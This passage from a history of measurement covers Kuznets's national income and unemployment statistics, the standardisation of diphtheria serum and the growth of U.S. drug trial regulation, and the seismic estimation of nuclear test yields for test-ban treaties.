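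Kuznets left unpaid housework out of the 1934 estimates because he had no reliable way to value it and considered it part of family life rather than business. He knew that this omission made the estimates exaggerate the fall in what people produced during the Depression, when families bought less and did more for themselves. Leaving out most earnings from odd jobs had a similar effect.

In 1941 he made a conjectural estimate that housewives' services were worth $23 billion in 1929, more than a quarter of national income. Adding $23 billion to income produced in both 1929 and 1932 would reduce the fall in income between those years from 53 percent to 41 percent. The proper correction is probably smaller, because the wages used to value housework also fell.

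Other boundaries followed the law. Kuznets excluded bootlegging and theft because he thought an investigator should not impose his own values and that the legal code most clearly expressed what society condemned. Income from selling whiskey therefore began to count when Prohibition ended in 1933, even if people drank no more of it.

Kuznets expected people to overlook these choices. He wrote in the U.S. Department of Commerce report that "the welfare of a nation can, therefore, scarcely be inferred" from its national income. He complained that people too often took a 30 percent decline in income, even at constant prices, to mean that productivity and welfare had both fallen 30 percent. His remedy was to publish the parts in as much detail as he could, in a report with about 200 tables, so that readers who disagreed with his boundaries could calculate a different total.

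### Whether to count weapons

Military spending caused the most trouble in deciding what to count. Kuznets thought national income should measure the goods and services that benefit individuals. In Rockoff's illustration of this position, the price of wheat already covers the cost of the scarecrow that protected it, so counting the scarecrow separately counts it twice. Armed forces protect the country's production in much the same way, so in peacetime Kuznets wanted to leave most of their cost out. He made an exception for a major war, when supplying the forces was temporarily as important as supplying consumers.

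Whether the wartime economy had grown depended on the definition of net national product. Between 1941 and 1943, net national product fell 7 or 8 percent by Kuznets's peacetime definition but rose 16 to 36 percent by his wartime definition. The size of the rise depended on how efficient he assumed the munitions factories to be.

Milton Gilbert took charge of the Commerce Department's national income estimates in 1941. Early in 1942 the White House proposed spending $56 billion on defence in 1943. Analysts subtracted this from an expected national income of $110 billion, which left $54 billion for civilians and the rest of government. The same subtraction for 1941 left $81 billion, so they seemed to face a cut of a third.

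Gilbert objected that the subtraction mixed two kinds of valuation. The defence figure was what the government would pay for weapons, and those prices covered the makers' taxes and the wear on their machines. National income excluded both. He proposed using gross national product (GNP), which included them. This made sense for planning a war, because the government could spend the taxes on weapons and firms could put off replacing their machines. Kane reports that, by this measure, only about 10 percent of the war output would have to come at the expense of consumer services, goods such as food and clothing, and the government's civilian work. Another 48 percent would come from private investment and durable goods such as cars, and the rest from more employment, longer hours and higher productivity.

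Kuznets also used income estimates for military planning. In August 1942, as chief economist of the War Production Board's planning committee, he argued that the armed services planned to buy more than the economy could make, which would leave them with tanks without treads. After a bitter dispute, the services cut some of their immediate plans and lengthened the timetable for invading Europe. Rockoff cautions that it is hard to say what would have happened otherwise.

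After the war Kuznets wanted to go back to his peacetime definition, but the Department kept all military spending in GNP. Its rule was easier to apply because officials did not have to ask what a purchase was for. Anything that governments or households bought counted as a final product, as did the buildings and equipment that businesses bought. Kuznets's approach required someone to decide which government services helped businesses, and which household purchases, such as train fares to work, were costs of earning a living. George Jaszi, who worked under Gilbert, argued that nobody could separate the government's services to businesses from its services to individuals. This fits Porter's argument that officials prefer numbers they can defend without asking people to trust their judgement.

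The politics of the late 1940s also favoured Gilbert's version. The Cold War kept the armed forces large, and the Employment Act of 1946 gave the government a role in stabilising the economy. Economists who followed John Maynard Keynes wanted the total to include all government purchases, military and civilian, because they expected both kinds to create jobs.

Kuznets attacked the Department's accounts in print in 1948, complaining that its method guaranteed that government spending would raise measured growth even if nobody was better off. He was right, but Gilbert and his colleagues did not claim to measure welfare, and their total was the more useful one for deciding how many tanks the country could build.

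### Counting the unemployed

Unemployment was harder to measure than income, because no agency kept records of people without jobs. Payrolls showed how many workers a factory had dropped but not whether they had found work elsewhere. In January 1930 Hoover, by then president, announced that employment was rising. Frances Perkins, the industrial commissioner of New York State, checked her own state's figures and told reporters that he was wrong.

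The April 1930 census found about 2.4 million people who were out of work and looking for a job. It separately counted about 750,000 who were on layoff without pay. Critics thought the first figure was far too low, and Charles Persons, the economist in charge of the count, resigned in protest. Meanwhile, Congress was considering three unemployment bills, one of which called for monthly employment statistics. The hearing record *Unemployment in the United States* includes a letter from economists, statisticians and social workers who believed the bills would lay the foundations of a permanent national programme. The statistics bill became law in July 1930, but the figures it required still came from employers.

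For most of the 1930s, estimators had to calculate unemployment by subtracting the number of people with jobs from the number they thought wanted one. Nathan's national income section, which the Commerce Department made permanent after Kuznets's report, also produced annual unemployment estimates, as Fogel, Fogel and colleagues (2013) describe in *The Emergence of National Income Accounting as a Tool of Economic Policy*. Subtraction magnifies small errors. If 50 million people want work and 40 million have it, 10 million are unemployed. Overestimating the first number by 2 percent and underestimating the second by 2 percent gives 11.8 million, which is 18 percent too high.

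In November 1937 the government tried to count the unemployed by mail. Letter carriers delivered a card to every household on their routes, and anyone unemployed was supposed to fill it in and post it back. About 7.8 million people did so, including some 2 million on work relief. Registration was voluntary, and the government could not tell from the cards how many people had ignored them.

To check the registration, Calvert Dedrick and Morris Hansen, statisticians at the Census Bureau, drew a random sample of about 2 percent of postal routes and had the carriers question every household on them. The sample implied that nearly 11 million people were unemployed, so the registration had missed more than a quarter of them. A statistician can calculate the likely error of a random sample from the sample itself, and in a national sample of this size it was small. Many officials had assumed that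 a full count must be better than a sample, but the registration's error came from people who did not reply, and collecting more cards from willing people would not have revealed it.

The government had no tested private survey of national unemployment to borrow. Federal statisticians developed a working survey themselves, drawing partly on academic sampling theory, notably a 1934 paper by the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman. A regular count began ten years after the quarrel of 1930, whereas Kuznets had needed one year for national income. This seems to support the idea that governments move faster when they can borrow a ready-made private method, but the difference in data probably mattered at least as much. Kuznets could work largely from existing records, while an unemployment count required a new way of questioning households.

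The monthly unemployment survey began in 1940 under the Works Progress Administration, the federal agency that ran work relief. Interviewers asked a sample of households what each adult had done in a particular week. The survey classed people as employed if they had worked and as unemployed if they had no work and were looking for it. Together, these two groups made up the labour force. Earlier censuses had recorded each person's usual occupation, so a carpenter who had given up looking for work might still count as a worker, while a school-leaver looking for a first job might not.

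The Census Bureau took over the survey in 1942. Tests then showed that its questions missed many people who worked part-time or irregularly, including relatives who worked unpaid on family farms. Households tended to describe them by their main activity, such as keeping house or going to school. In July 1945 the Bureau changed the questionnaire so that interviewers asked separately whether such people had also done any work that week.

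## Medicines judged without knowing how they work, 1897 to 1991

In 1895, German officials began certifying the strength of a new medicine, a serum against diphtheria, although nobody could isolate its active ingredient or say what it was made of. Diphtheria killed about 60,000 children a year in the German Empire. The bacterium that causes it releases a toxin. Emil Behring, an army doctor in Berlin, and his colleagues had found that injecting an animal with slowly increasing doses of the toxin made it immune, and that serum from its blood then protected other animals. They called whatever in the serum gave this protection "antitoxin".

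Companies made diphtheria serum in horses. Its strength depended on the toxin, the horse and the day of bleeding, and Hardy (2010), in *Questions of quality*, reports that Danish producers also blamed the variation on circumstances they did not understand. German officials had reason to be careful because in 1890 the bacteriologist Robert Koch had announced a cure for tuberculosis that did not work. Several patients died after taking it, and the health authorities did not intervene. Hüntelmann (2007), in *Diphtheria serum and serotherapy*, describes how closely officials controlled the new serum. A medical official watched the bleeding at each plant, a state laboratory tested samples, and from April 1895 nobody could legally sell serum without a state certificate.

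### Ehrlich's unit

Pharmacists could measure a powder by weight, but a serum's weight did not show how much antitoxin it contained. Behring's test, which Huddleston's *Therapeutic Use of Antitoxin* described in April 1895, measured how much serum it took to save a guinea pig. The tester found the smallest amount of toxin that killed a 250-gram guinea pig, mixed ten times that amount with some serum, and injected the mixture. If the animal died, he tried again with more serum. Behring called a serum "normal" if a tenth of a cubic centimetre saved the animal from this tenfold dose. He defined one unit as the antitoxin in a full cubic centimetre of normal serum, enough to protect against about 100 lethal doses.

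The test relied on the toxin keeping its strength, but Paul Ehrlich, who ran the state testing institute, found that toxin became less poisonous with age while still using up as much antitoxin. Suppose a cubic centimetre of fresh toxin contains 100 lethal doses and uses up one unit of antitoxin. Some months later it contains only 50 lethal doses but still uses up one unit. A tester who wants 100 lethal doses now takes two cubic centimetres, needs twice as much serum to save the guinea pig, and concludes that the serum is half as strong as it really is.

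In 1897 Ehrlich solved the problem by making a serum the fixed standard instead of a toxin. He had identified water, oxygen, light and heat as the causes of decay, so he dried a batch of serum and sealed it in glass tubes with the air pumped out. An electric lamp factory supplied the apparatus for emptying the tubes, according to *Paul Ehrlich as a Commercial Scientist and Research Administrator* (Liebenau, 1990). To test a new serum, a tester first found how much of his current toxin, mixed with exactly one unit of the standard serum, was just enough to kill a guinea pig in four days. He then mixed that amount of toxin with varying amounts of the new serum, and the amount of serum that gave the same result contained one unit. The age of the toxin no longer mattered much, because he had just measured it against the standard.

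Laboratories in different countries could also use the same standard. In 1896 *The Lancet* had tested serum from nine producers in five countries and found strengths far from those on the labels. The United States government based its official unit on Ehrlich's serum (Rosenau, 1905, *Immunity unit for standardizing diphtheria antitoxin*).

How well a serum protected guinea pigs was a proxy for how well it would protect children. Evidence that the proxy was good came from Berlin hospitals, where doctors gave serum to 220 children with diphtheria in the spring of 1894. Hüntelmann reports that 23.6 percent of them died, compared with a usual rate above 50 percent. But the usual rate came from earlier patients, and some diphtheria epidemics were milder than others, so the serum may not explain the whole difference.

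### The laws of 1902 and 1938

A serum could contain the stated number of units and still kill the patient. In 1901 a five-year-old girl in St. Louis died of tetanus after receiving diphtheria antitoxin. Junod's *Biologics Centennial* recounts that investigators traced the serum to a horse named Jim, which the city had destroyed after it caught tetanus. Two officials had nevertheless released some of the horse's serum, and twelve more children died. Soon afterwards nine children in New Jersey died from contaminated smallpox vaccine. Congress passed the Biologics Control Act in 1902 with almost no discussion. The Act required makers of serums and vaccines to hold a federal licence and to put expiry dates on their products.

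The Act did not cover ordinary drugs, which fell under a 1906 law that dealt mainly with false labels and adulteration. In 1937 a Tennessee company, Massengill, dissolved the new antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company had checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. The mixture killed 105 people according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 1995), or 107 according to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law History*. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons, so less than six gallons caused the deaths.

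The ingredients were what the company had said they were. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* explains that Massengill's only offence was to call the product an "elixir", a name reserved for medicines containing alcohol. A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress for five years, and the deaths led Congress to pass it. From June 1938 a company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked, before selling it. The company could then sell the drug unless the agency objected within a set period, normally 60 days.

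### The randomised trial

A doctor can seldom tell whether a drug works by watching the patients who take it, because some would have recovered without it and others would have died. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* shows how much this difficulty depends on the disease. Almost everyone with tuberculosis of the membranes around the brain died, so when patients survived on streptomycin, an antibiotic discovered in the 1940s, doctors could credit the drug. Tuberculosis of the lungs was much more common but far less predictable, so it was harder to tell whether the drug was responsible when a patient recovered.

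Doctors needed a comparison with similar patients who went without the drug. In Copenhagen in the 1890s, Johannes Fibiger gave diphtheria serum only to patients who arrived on alternate days. Eight of the 239 patients given the serum died, compared with 30 of the 245 who went without it. This method is open to bias because the admitting doctor knows which days patients get the serum, and can admit a very sick child on the day that seems better for the child.

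Britain's Medical Research Council removed that choice in its streptomycin trial, which it reported in the *British Medical Journal* in 1948. The country had too little streptomycin for everyone who might benefit, which made it easier to justify leaving some patients without it. The trial went as follows:

1. The organisers decided who could enter: people aged 15 to 30 with severe, recent tuberculosis in both lungs, for whom the usual treatment of collapsing a lung was unsuitable.
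2. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill used random numbers to assign each place in the trial either to streptomycin and bed rest or to bed rest alone. He put the assignments in sealed envelopes.
3. A panel accepted each patient before anyone opened the envelope, so no doctor could steer a patient into one group.
4. Fifty-five patients received streptomycin for four months as well as bed rest, and 52 had bed rest alone.
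5. Specialists judged the chest X-rays without knowing which patients had received the drug, and the organisers counted the deaths.

After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died (7 percent), against 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone (27 percent). If the drug had made no difference, the probability of so few of the 18 deaths occurring in the streptomycin group would have been less than one in a hundred.

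With random allocation, any difference between the groups at the start is due to chance, including differences that nobody thought to measure. A statistician can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce without any theory of how the drug works.

A trial does require three other things. First, the product has to be consistent. If one patient's injection had been five times as strong as another's, the result would not have applied to any particular medicine, so a trial of diphtheria serum would have needed something like Ehrlich's unit first. Second, the two groups of patients must be comparable with each other and with the people who will later take the drug. Randomisation only takes care of the first comparison. Third, the trial needs countable outcomes and enough patients for the important ones to occur. A side effect that occurs in one patient in a thousand would have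 had about a 95 percent chance of not appearing among the 55 people on streptomycin.

The organisers must also count deaths at the right time. Five years after the trial began, 32 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, as had 35 of the other 52. The early benefit had mostly disappeared, largely because the bacteria became resistant. Doctors later prevented resistance by adding other drugs, as *Mind the gap* describes. The six-month result was still correct, but a patient would have wanted to know the five-year result too.

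### Thalidomide and the efficacy law

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that doctors abroad also gave for morning sickness. Asimov Press's *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs* describes the application as typical of the time. It contained short animal studies and testimonials from European doctors, but no controlled trials in people and no tests of the drug's effect on a fetus. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept asking for better data, and each incomplete answer restarted the 60-day review period. At first she was worried about reports of nerve damage. In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide.

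Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. By then it had given tablets to more than a thousand American doctors for what it called investigational use, which did not require the FDA's permission. The agency examined drugs that companies wanted to sell, but a gap in reporting requirements meant it knew little about those they were giving away as experiments.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which Congress passed that October, brought such experiments under federal supervision. They also required companies to prove a new drug was effective, with "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies, and to get FDA approval before selling it. The efficacy requirement was an odd response to thalidomide, which was an effective sedative and which Kelsey had kept off the market using the safety law of 1938. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating drug companies'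 prices and claims, and the scandal gave him the votes for a bill he already wanted.

### The review of drugs already on sale

The new requirement also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 for safety alone. The agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to assess them first, then published its own findings. Karst (2016), in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*, reproduces the FDA's summary for a congressional committee. The review covered about 3,400 products, whose makers claimed they treated more than 16,000 conditions between them. By 1984 the agency had found about 2,225 products effective for at least one of their uses.

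Another 1,051 products, or about 31 percent, failed, and 167 cases were still pending. A product passed if at least one of its claims was supported, so the share of claims that failed was probably higher than 31 percent. Failure meant that a drug lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness, which does not prove that it had no effect. Some makers may have decided that an old, cheap drug was not worth a new trial.

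The review was also slow. The FDA estimated that for each product it had approved, five identical or similar ones were on the market without their own approval. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* explains that a drug may stay on sale until its case is closed, which gave makers a reason to ask for hearings. In May 2026, the agency issued a final decision on pills combining two kinds of sex hormone, in a case whose first docket number dates from 1976. A few other cases, including one on amphetamines, remain open.

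### The heart drugs that raised deaths

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and doctors knew that such a beat could set off a fatal rhythm, so they prescribed drugs to suppress the beats. The theory was reasonable, but nobody had shown that suppressing the beats saved lives. The FDA approved one of these drugs, flecainide, in 1985, for a more serious rhythm disorder.

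The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, set out to show that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent deaths. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, patients had to have survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, with at least six extra beats an hour and no long runs of rapid beats. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient. Only patients whose extra beats were suppressed were then randomly allocated, so everyone in the main comparison had already responded well by the usual measure.

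The trial's safety board stopped the use of flecainide and a similar drug, encainide, in April 1989. Debra Echt and colleagues published the full results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. Patients had been in the trial for an average of ten months.

| | Flecainide or encainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
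| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate. Over ten months, a doctor with twenty such patients would have expected one or two deaths with the drugs and perhaps one without them. Heart attack survivors often die suddenly, so even a careful doctor was unlikely to notice the difference, but would have seen the extra beats disappear from the recordings. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that investigators then tested a third drug, moricizine, and had to stop that trial too because of deaths and cardiac arrests.

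An earlier trial had a similar result. In 1980 Cowley and colleagues gave a related drug, lorcainide, to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that nine patients on the drug and one on the placebo had died by the sixth week. Among those with heart recordings that week, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe rhythm disturbances, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The investigators concluded that the drug was effective against arrhythmia. But patients who had died had no recording that week, so their deaths did not count against the drug on this measure. The team thought the extra deaths were probably due to chance. The maker dropped lorcainide for commercial reasons, and the study was not published until 1993.

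This is an example of the causal kind of Goodhart's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate with wedding rings. Extra beats were a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them did not repair the damage. The drugs also slow the heart's electrical signal, which in scarred muscle can probably start the rhythm that doctors were trying to prevent.

*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a dispute among philosophers of medicine over the wider lesson. Jeremy Howick argues that the case shows doctors should trust statistical evidence over reasoning about mechanisms. Bennett Holman replies that drug companies' money distorted the evidence so badly that the case can't settle which kind of evidence is better. Holman has a point about the history, but it doesn't weaken the practical case for counting deaths.

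According to *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, medical guidelines then extended the trial's result to people with several other kinds of heart disease, warning against the whole class of drugs without data on those people. The wider warning may have been prudent, but the trial had not shown that it was needed.

### Whether the trials cost too much

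The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the 1962 law in 1973. The number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, but *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which supports his side, reports that he found little evidence of a fall in the share that were ineffective. He concluded that the market had already punished sellers of useless drugs enough to leave "little room for improvement by a regulatory agency". The same source adds that a trial costs about as much for a rare disease as for a common one, so the rule discourages treatments for rare diseases most.

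The review of older drugs is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's conclusion. After years on sale, three products in ten lacked substantial evidence for even one use, which is surprising if the market had been removing useless drugs. His defenders could answer that the review counted products rather than prescriptions, and that the products that failed may have sold poorly.

Comparing the years before and after 1962 may also measure only part of the effect of regulation, good or bad. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that FDA reviewers were already considering efficacy in the 1950s, and that the 1962 law partly wrote their existing practice into statute. Similarly, comparing the years before and after 1852 could not separate the effect of the steamboat law from that of the better boilers that arrived with it.

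Other critics think the FDA approves drugs too easily. In 1997 Congress widened the use of fast-track approval, including approval based on surrogate endpoints, which are proxies such as heart rhythm or tumour size. Sidney Wolfe of the advocacy group Public Citizen argued in The Scientist's *Is the FDA's drug review process breaking down?* that standards of safety and efficacy had declined significantly as reviews sped up. For a slow disease, relying on a proxy can get a useful drug to patients years earlier, but it can also lead the FDA to approve another drug that, like flecainide, improves the proxy and harms patients.

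Neither side can easily add up the harms. A death caused by an approved drug may eventually come to light in a trial or a lawsuit, but the death of someone waiting for a drug is recorded only as a death from the disease. The harm from a delay also depends on what happens to untreated patients. Requiring a randomised trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis of the brain would have condemned the untreated group to near-certain death, when a few survivors had already shown that the drug worked. But most of the heart patients would have lived without flecainide, and waiting for a trial would have saved some of those it killed.

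## Nuclear tests measured from a distance, 1958 to 1996

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear explosions. Fallout from open-air tests had led many people to call for a ban, but the American government would not agree to one unless it could detect violations. Sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal most tests in the air or the oceans. A deep underground explosion would release no debris, so the only sign of it from far away would be seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

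The two sides disagreed about the purpose of the meeting, which they called the Conference of Experts. Soviet officials thought a ban was a political decision and the technical talks were a formality on the way to it. The Americans thought the talks would show whether a ban was possible.

### The Geneva network

Nearly everything the experts knew about underground nuclear explosions came from Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada in September 1957. (One kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.) The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American tests, first announced that no instrument more than 400 kilometres away had detected Rainier. After scientists objected, the Commission raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording from Alaska. But Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the Alaskan recording contained many other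 signals of about the same size within 24 hours. Anyone who didn't already know when Rainier had gone off would have needed matching signals from other stations to pick it out.

The experts accepted only one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake, which was the direction the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the first wave to arrive, called the P-wave, should move the ground up at every distant station. In an earthquake, the ground should first move down at some stations. The Western delegation wanted a clear first motion at five stations. It would not rely on existing observatories, because a country could cheat by switching a few wires to reverse the recorded direction.

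The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. The Americans calculated that identifying 90 percent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's CIA account of the conference, describes how the two sides compromised by designing the network for five kilotons instead. It would have about ten ships and 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers. The experts expected it to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The Soviets thought the other 10 percent would amount to about 20 events a year, while the Americans thought about 100. The conference did not settle who would decide whether to inspect the sites of these events.

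### Two formulas from the same explosions

The experts needed to know how large an earthquake a five-kiloton explosion would resemble. Seismologists express the size of both as a magnitude, which they calculate from the logarithm of the ground motion, corrected for distance. An increase of one unit means that the ground moved ten times as much. The rule connecting magnitude to the yield of an explosion has the form

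m = a + b log10(Y)

where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, since the logarithm of one is zero. The slope b is the amount by which the magnitude rises when the yield increases tenfold. Seismologists find a and b from explosions whose yields they already know. Rainier, which the experts put at magnitude 4.25, gave them one point on this line, and one point cannot fix both constants.

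The United States carried out more underground tests in October 1958 as part of the Hardtack II series. Richards and Zavales count eight and consider only two of them, of 5 and 19 kilotons, good enough for judging the network. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, counts seven, of which five produced significant waves. The new data suggested that the best stations near Rainier had given unusually high readings, so American seismologists lowered its magnitude to 4.06. That made monitoring look harder, because weaker earthquakes are more common, so more of them would resemble an explosion of a given yield. The first motion was also harder to read against background noise than the experts had assumed.

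In January 1959 an American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the Geneva network would identify 90 percent of events only above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, rather than the 20 to 100 estimated earlier.

American and Soviet scientists argued over the data at a second meeting late in 1959. The Americans averaged all the readings. The Soviets left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where a layer deep in the Earth spreads out and weakens the waves. They also wanted to drop two California stations with very low readings. For one explosion, the Soviet average was 5.1 and the American average 4.8. Barth gives the formulas that each side fitted to the tests. Richards and Zavales give formulas that seismologists published in 1981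 for Nevada and in 1992 for Balapan, part of the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

| Formula | 1 kiloton | 5 kilotons | 20 kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, 1959: 3.65 + log Y | 3.65 | 4.35 | 4.95 |
| Soviet, 1959: 4.2 + 2/3 log Y | 4.20 | 4.67 | 5.07 |
| Nevada, 1981: 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | 3.92 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| Balapan, 1992: 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 4.45 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

The formulas of 1959 give nearly the same magnitude at 20 kilotons but differ by half a unit at one kiloton. By the American formula, 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets' final figure was 3,000. The later Nevada formula falls almost exactly halfway between the two at one kiloton, though the comparison is rough because seismologists in 1959 used several magnitude scales that did not quite agree. Both sides could defend how they treated the data. Leaving out stations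 known to read low removes an error, while using every reading stops an analyst from choosing the ones that suit him. But Barth found that the scientists divided by nationality on essentially every unresolved question, even the quality of the American seismograph, so their governments' positions on the ban probably affected which reasons they found convincing.

They also argued about cheating. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation who opposed a ban, had calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. This is called decoupling. Hans Bethe, who supported a ban, helped him present the theory. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to break it.

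### Paying for a science

Early in 1959, President Eisenhower's science adviser had asked a panel under Lloyd Berkner how to improve the network. The panel reported in March that posts with 100 seismometers instead of ten would make the first motion much easier to read, and that decoupling would probably reduce the apparent yield about tenfold. It also recommended spending about $18 million a year on research and better instruments, at a time when the American government was spending only about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology. The government provided the money, mostly through Project Vela Uniform, which the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency ran.

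Vela paid for a standard network of about 125 seismograph stations, most of them outside the United States. Before then, institutions had used many kinds of instrument and rarely shared their paper records. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded the two best Hardtack II explosions had instruments calibrated well enough to measure a magnitude. The new stations all recorded continuously in the same format, so analysts could compare signals from the same event recorded around the world. Their earthquake recordings also helped geologists work out how the continents move.

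Better records soon changed the figures negotiators had been using. Earlier estimates, extrapolated from the records of 1932 and 1936, put the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 at 600 a year. By the summer of 1962, the estimate was 170.

Researchers also found that the first-motion test was very unreliable, because P-waves often emerge so gradually from the background noise that nobody can tell whether the ground moved up or down first. A better test compared P-waves with surface waves, which spread along the ground. For P-waves of a given size, an explosion produces much weaker surface waves than a shallow earthquake does. Longshot, an American test in the Aleutian Islands in 1965, had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, while an earthquake with the same P-waves would have had a magnitude of about 6.1, or roughly 160 times the ground motion. The average difference in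 Nevada was smaller, about six times, but still large enough to distinguish explosions from earthquakes.

With the standard network, seismologists could apply this method to events down to magnitude 4.5. About 90 percent of these events were too deep or too far out at sea to be explosions, and seismologists could identify the rest by comparing their waves. But the method came too late for the negotiators. In the winter of 1962–63, President Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Nikita Khrushchev would accept only two or three. They settled for a treaty banning tests in the air, in space and under water, and over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 tests underground.

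### The rock under the test site

Anyone who applied a Nevada formula elsewhere had to assume that explosions of the same yield produce the same magnitude everywhere. In March 1960, Soviet engineers fired 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported that the waves were as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear explosion under Rainier's conditions. Latter refused to believe this without more details. Richards and Zavales think the report was about right. At the end of 1961, a three-kiloton American test in New Mexico salt produced stronger signals than an earlier five-kiloton test in Nevada. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), Longshot had a yield of 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave 300.

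Much of the difference comes from the rock deep below the test sites. The Earth's upper mantle is unusually hot under Nevada, and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of a P-wave's energy. The rock under eastern Kazakhstan is old, cold and solid, and lets more of the energy through. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, put the resulting difference, which seismologists call the site bias, at about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units.

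The bias could have produced a treaty that let the United States test much larger explosions than the Soviet Union. In 1960 both governments were willing to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which the Americans thought corresponded to about 20 kilotons. By the later formulas, that limit would have allowed tests of up to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 in Kazakhstan.

### The 150-kiloton limit

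The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set its limit in kilotons, so each side had to estimate the yields of the other's tests from their seismic magnitudes. Van der Vink and Paine recount that the American arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow. The Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. Stations abroad could monitor compliance with any of these limits, so the choice probably had more to do with the American weapons programme than with measurement.

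Both countries said they would respect the limit from 1976, but neither ratified the treaty. It required them to exchange geological data and the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. Some senators then opposed ratifying it because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately, which delayed the exchange of data that would have helped to settle the question.

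If the bias makes a signal d magnitude units stronger than it would have been in Nevada, the formula overestimates the yield by a factor of 10^(d/b). Suppose the Soviets explode a 150-kiloton device, d is 0.4, the top of the Office's range, and b is 0.75, as in the Balapan formula. The factor is then about 3.4, and the estimate is about 510 kilotons. This is only an illustration, because the government kept its own constants secret. An analyst can remove the error by subtracting the bias from the magnitude before applying the formula, but subtracting too little leaves a large part of the error.

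| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield of a 150-kiloton explosion |
|---|---|
| None | 510 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 280 kilotons |
| 0.3 | 200 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |

The Air Force office that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above the limit in 1976, and the Carter administration protested privately to Moscow. In 1977 the office's own scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction. Van der Vink and Paine report that the panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives the official correction as 0.2.

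The panel's caution made sense for a warning system, since a false alarm may do less harm than a missed violation. But a deliberately high estimate is poor evidence that a country has broken a treaty. From 1981 the government used such estimates to accuse the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

### Checking the Soviet yields

Evernden and Marsh looked for measurements that the hot rock under Nevada would not distort. Surface waves mostly bypass it, so they compared the yields of 33 Soviet explosions calculated from surface waves with those calculated from P-waves. Without a correction, the P-waves gave yields three to four times larger. A correction of 0.2 was too small to make the two agree, but 0.35 worked for the Soviet site in the Arctic, and 0.45 worked better for Kazakhstan. Waves also travel more slowly through hot rock, and the difference in travel times between Nevada and Kazakhstan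 implied a correction of about 0.45.

They also compared the two countries' weapons programmes. Without a correction, the Soviets seemed to have carried out no tests between 10 and 14 kilotons from 1964 to 1966, although American designers regularly tested the first stage of a hydrogen bomb at about that size. With a large correction, the Soviet pattern looked much like the American one. This argument assumes the two countries built similar bombs, so it is weaker than the evidence from the waves, but it is not subject to the same possible errors.

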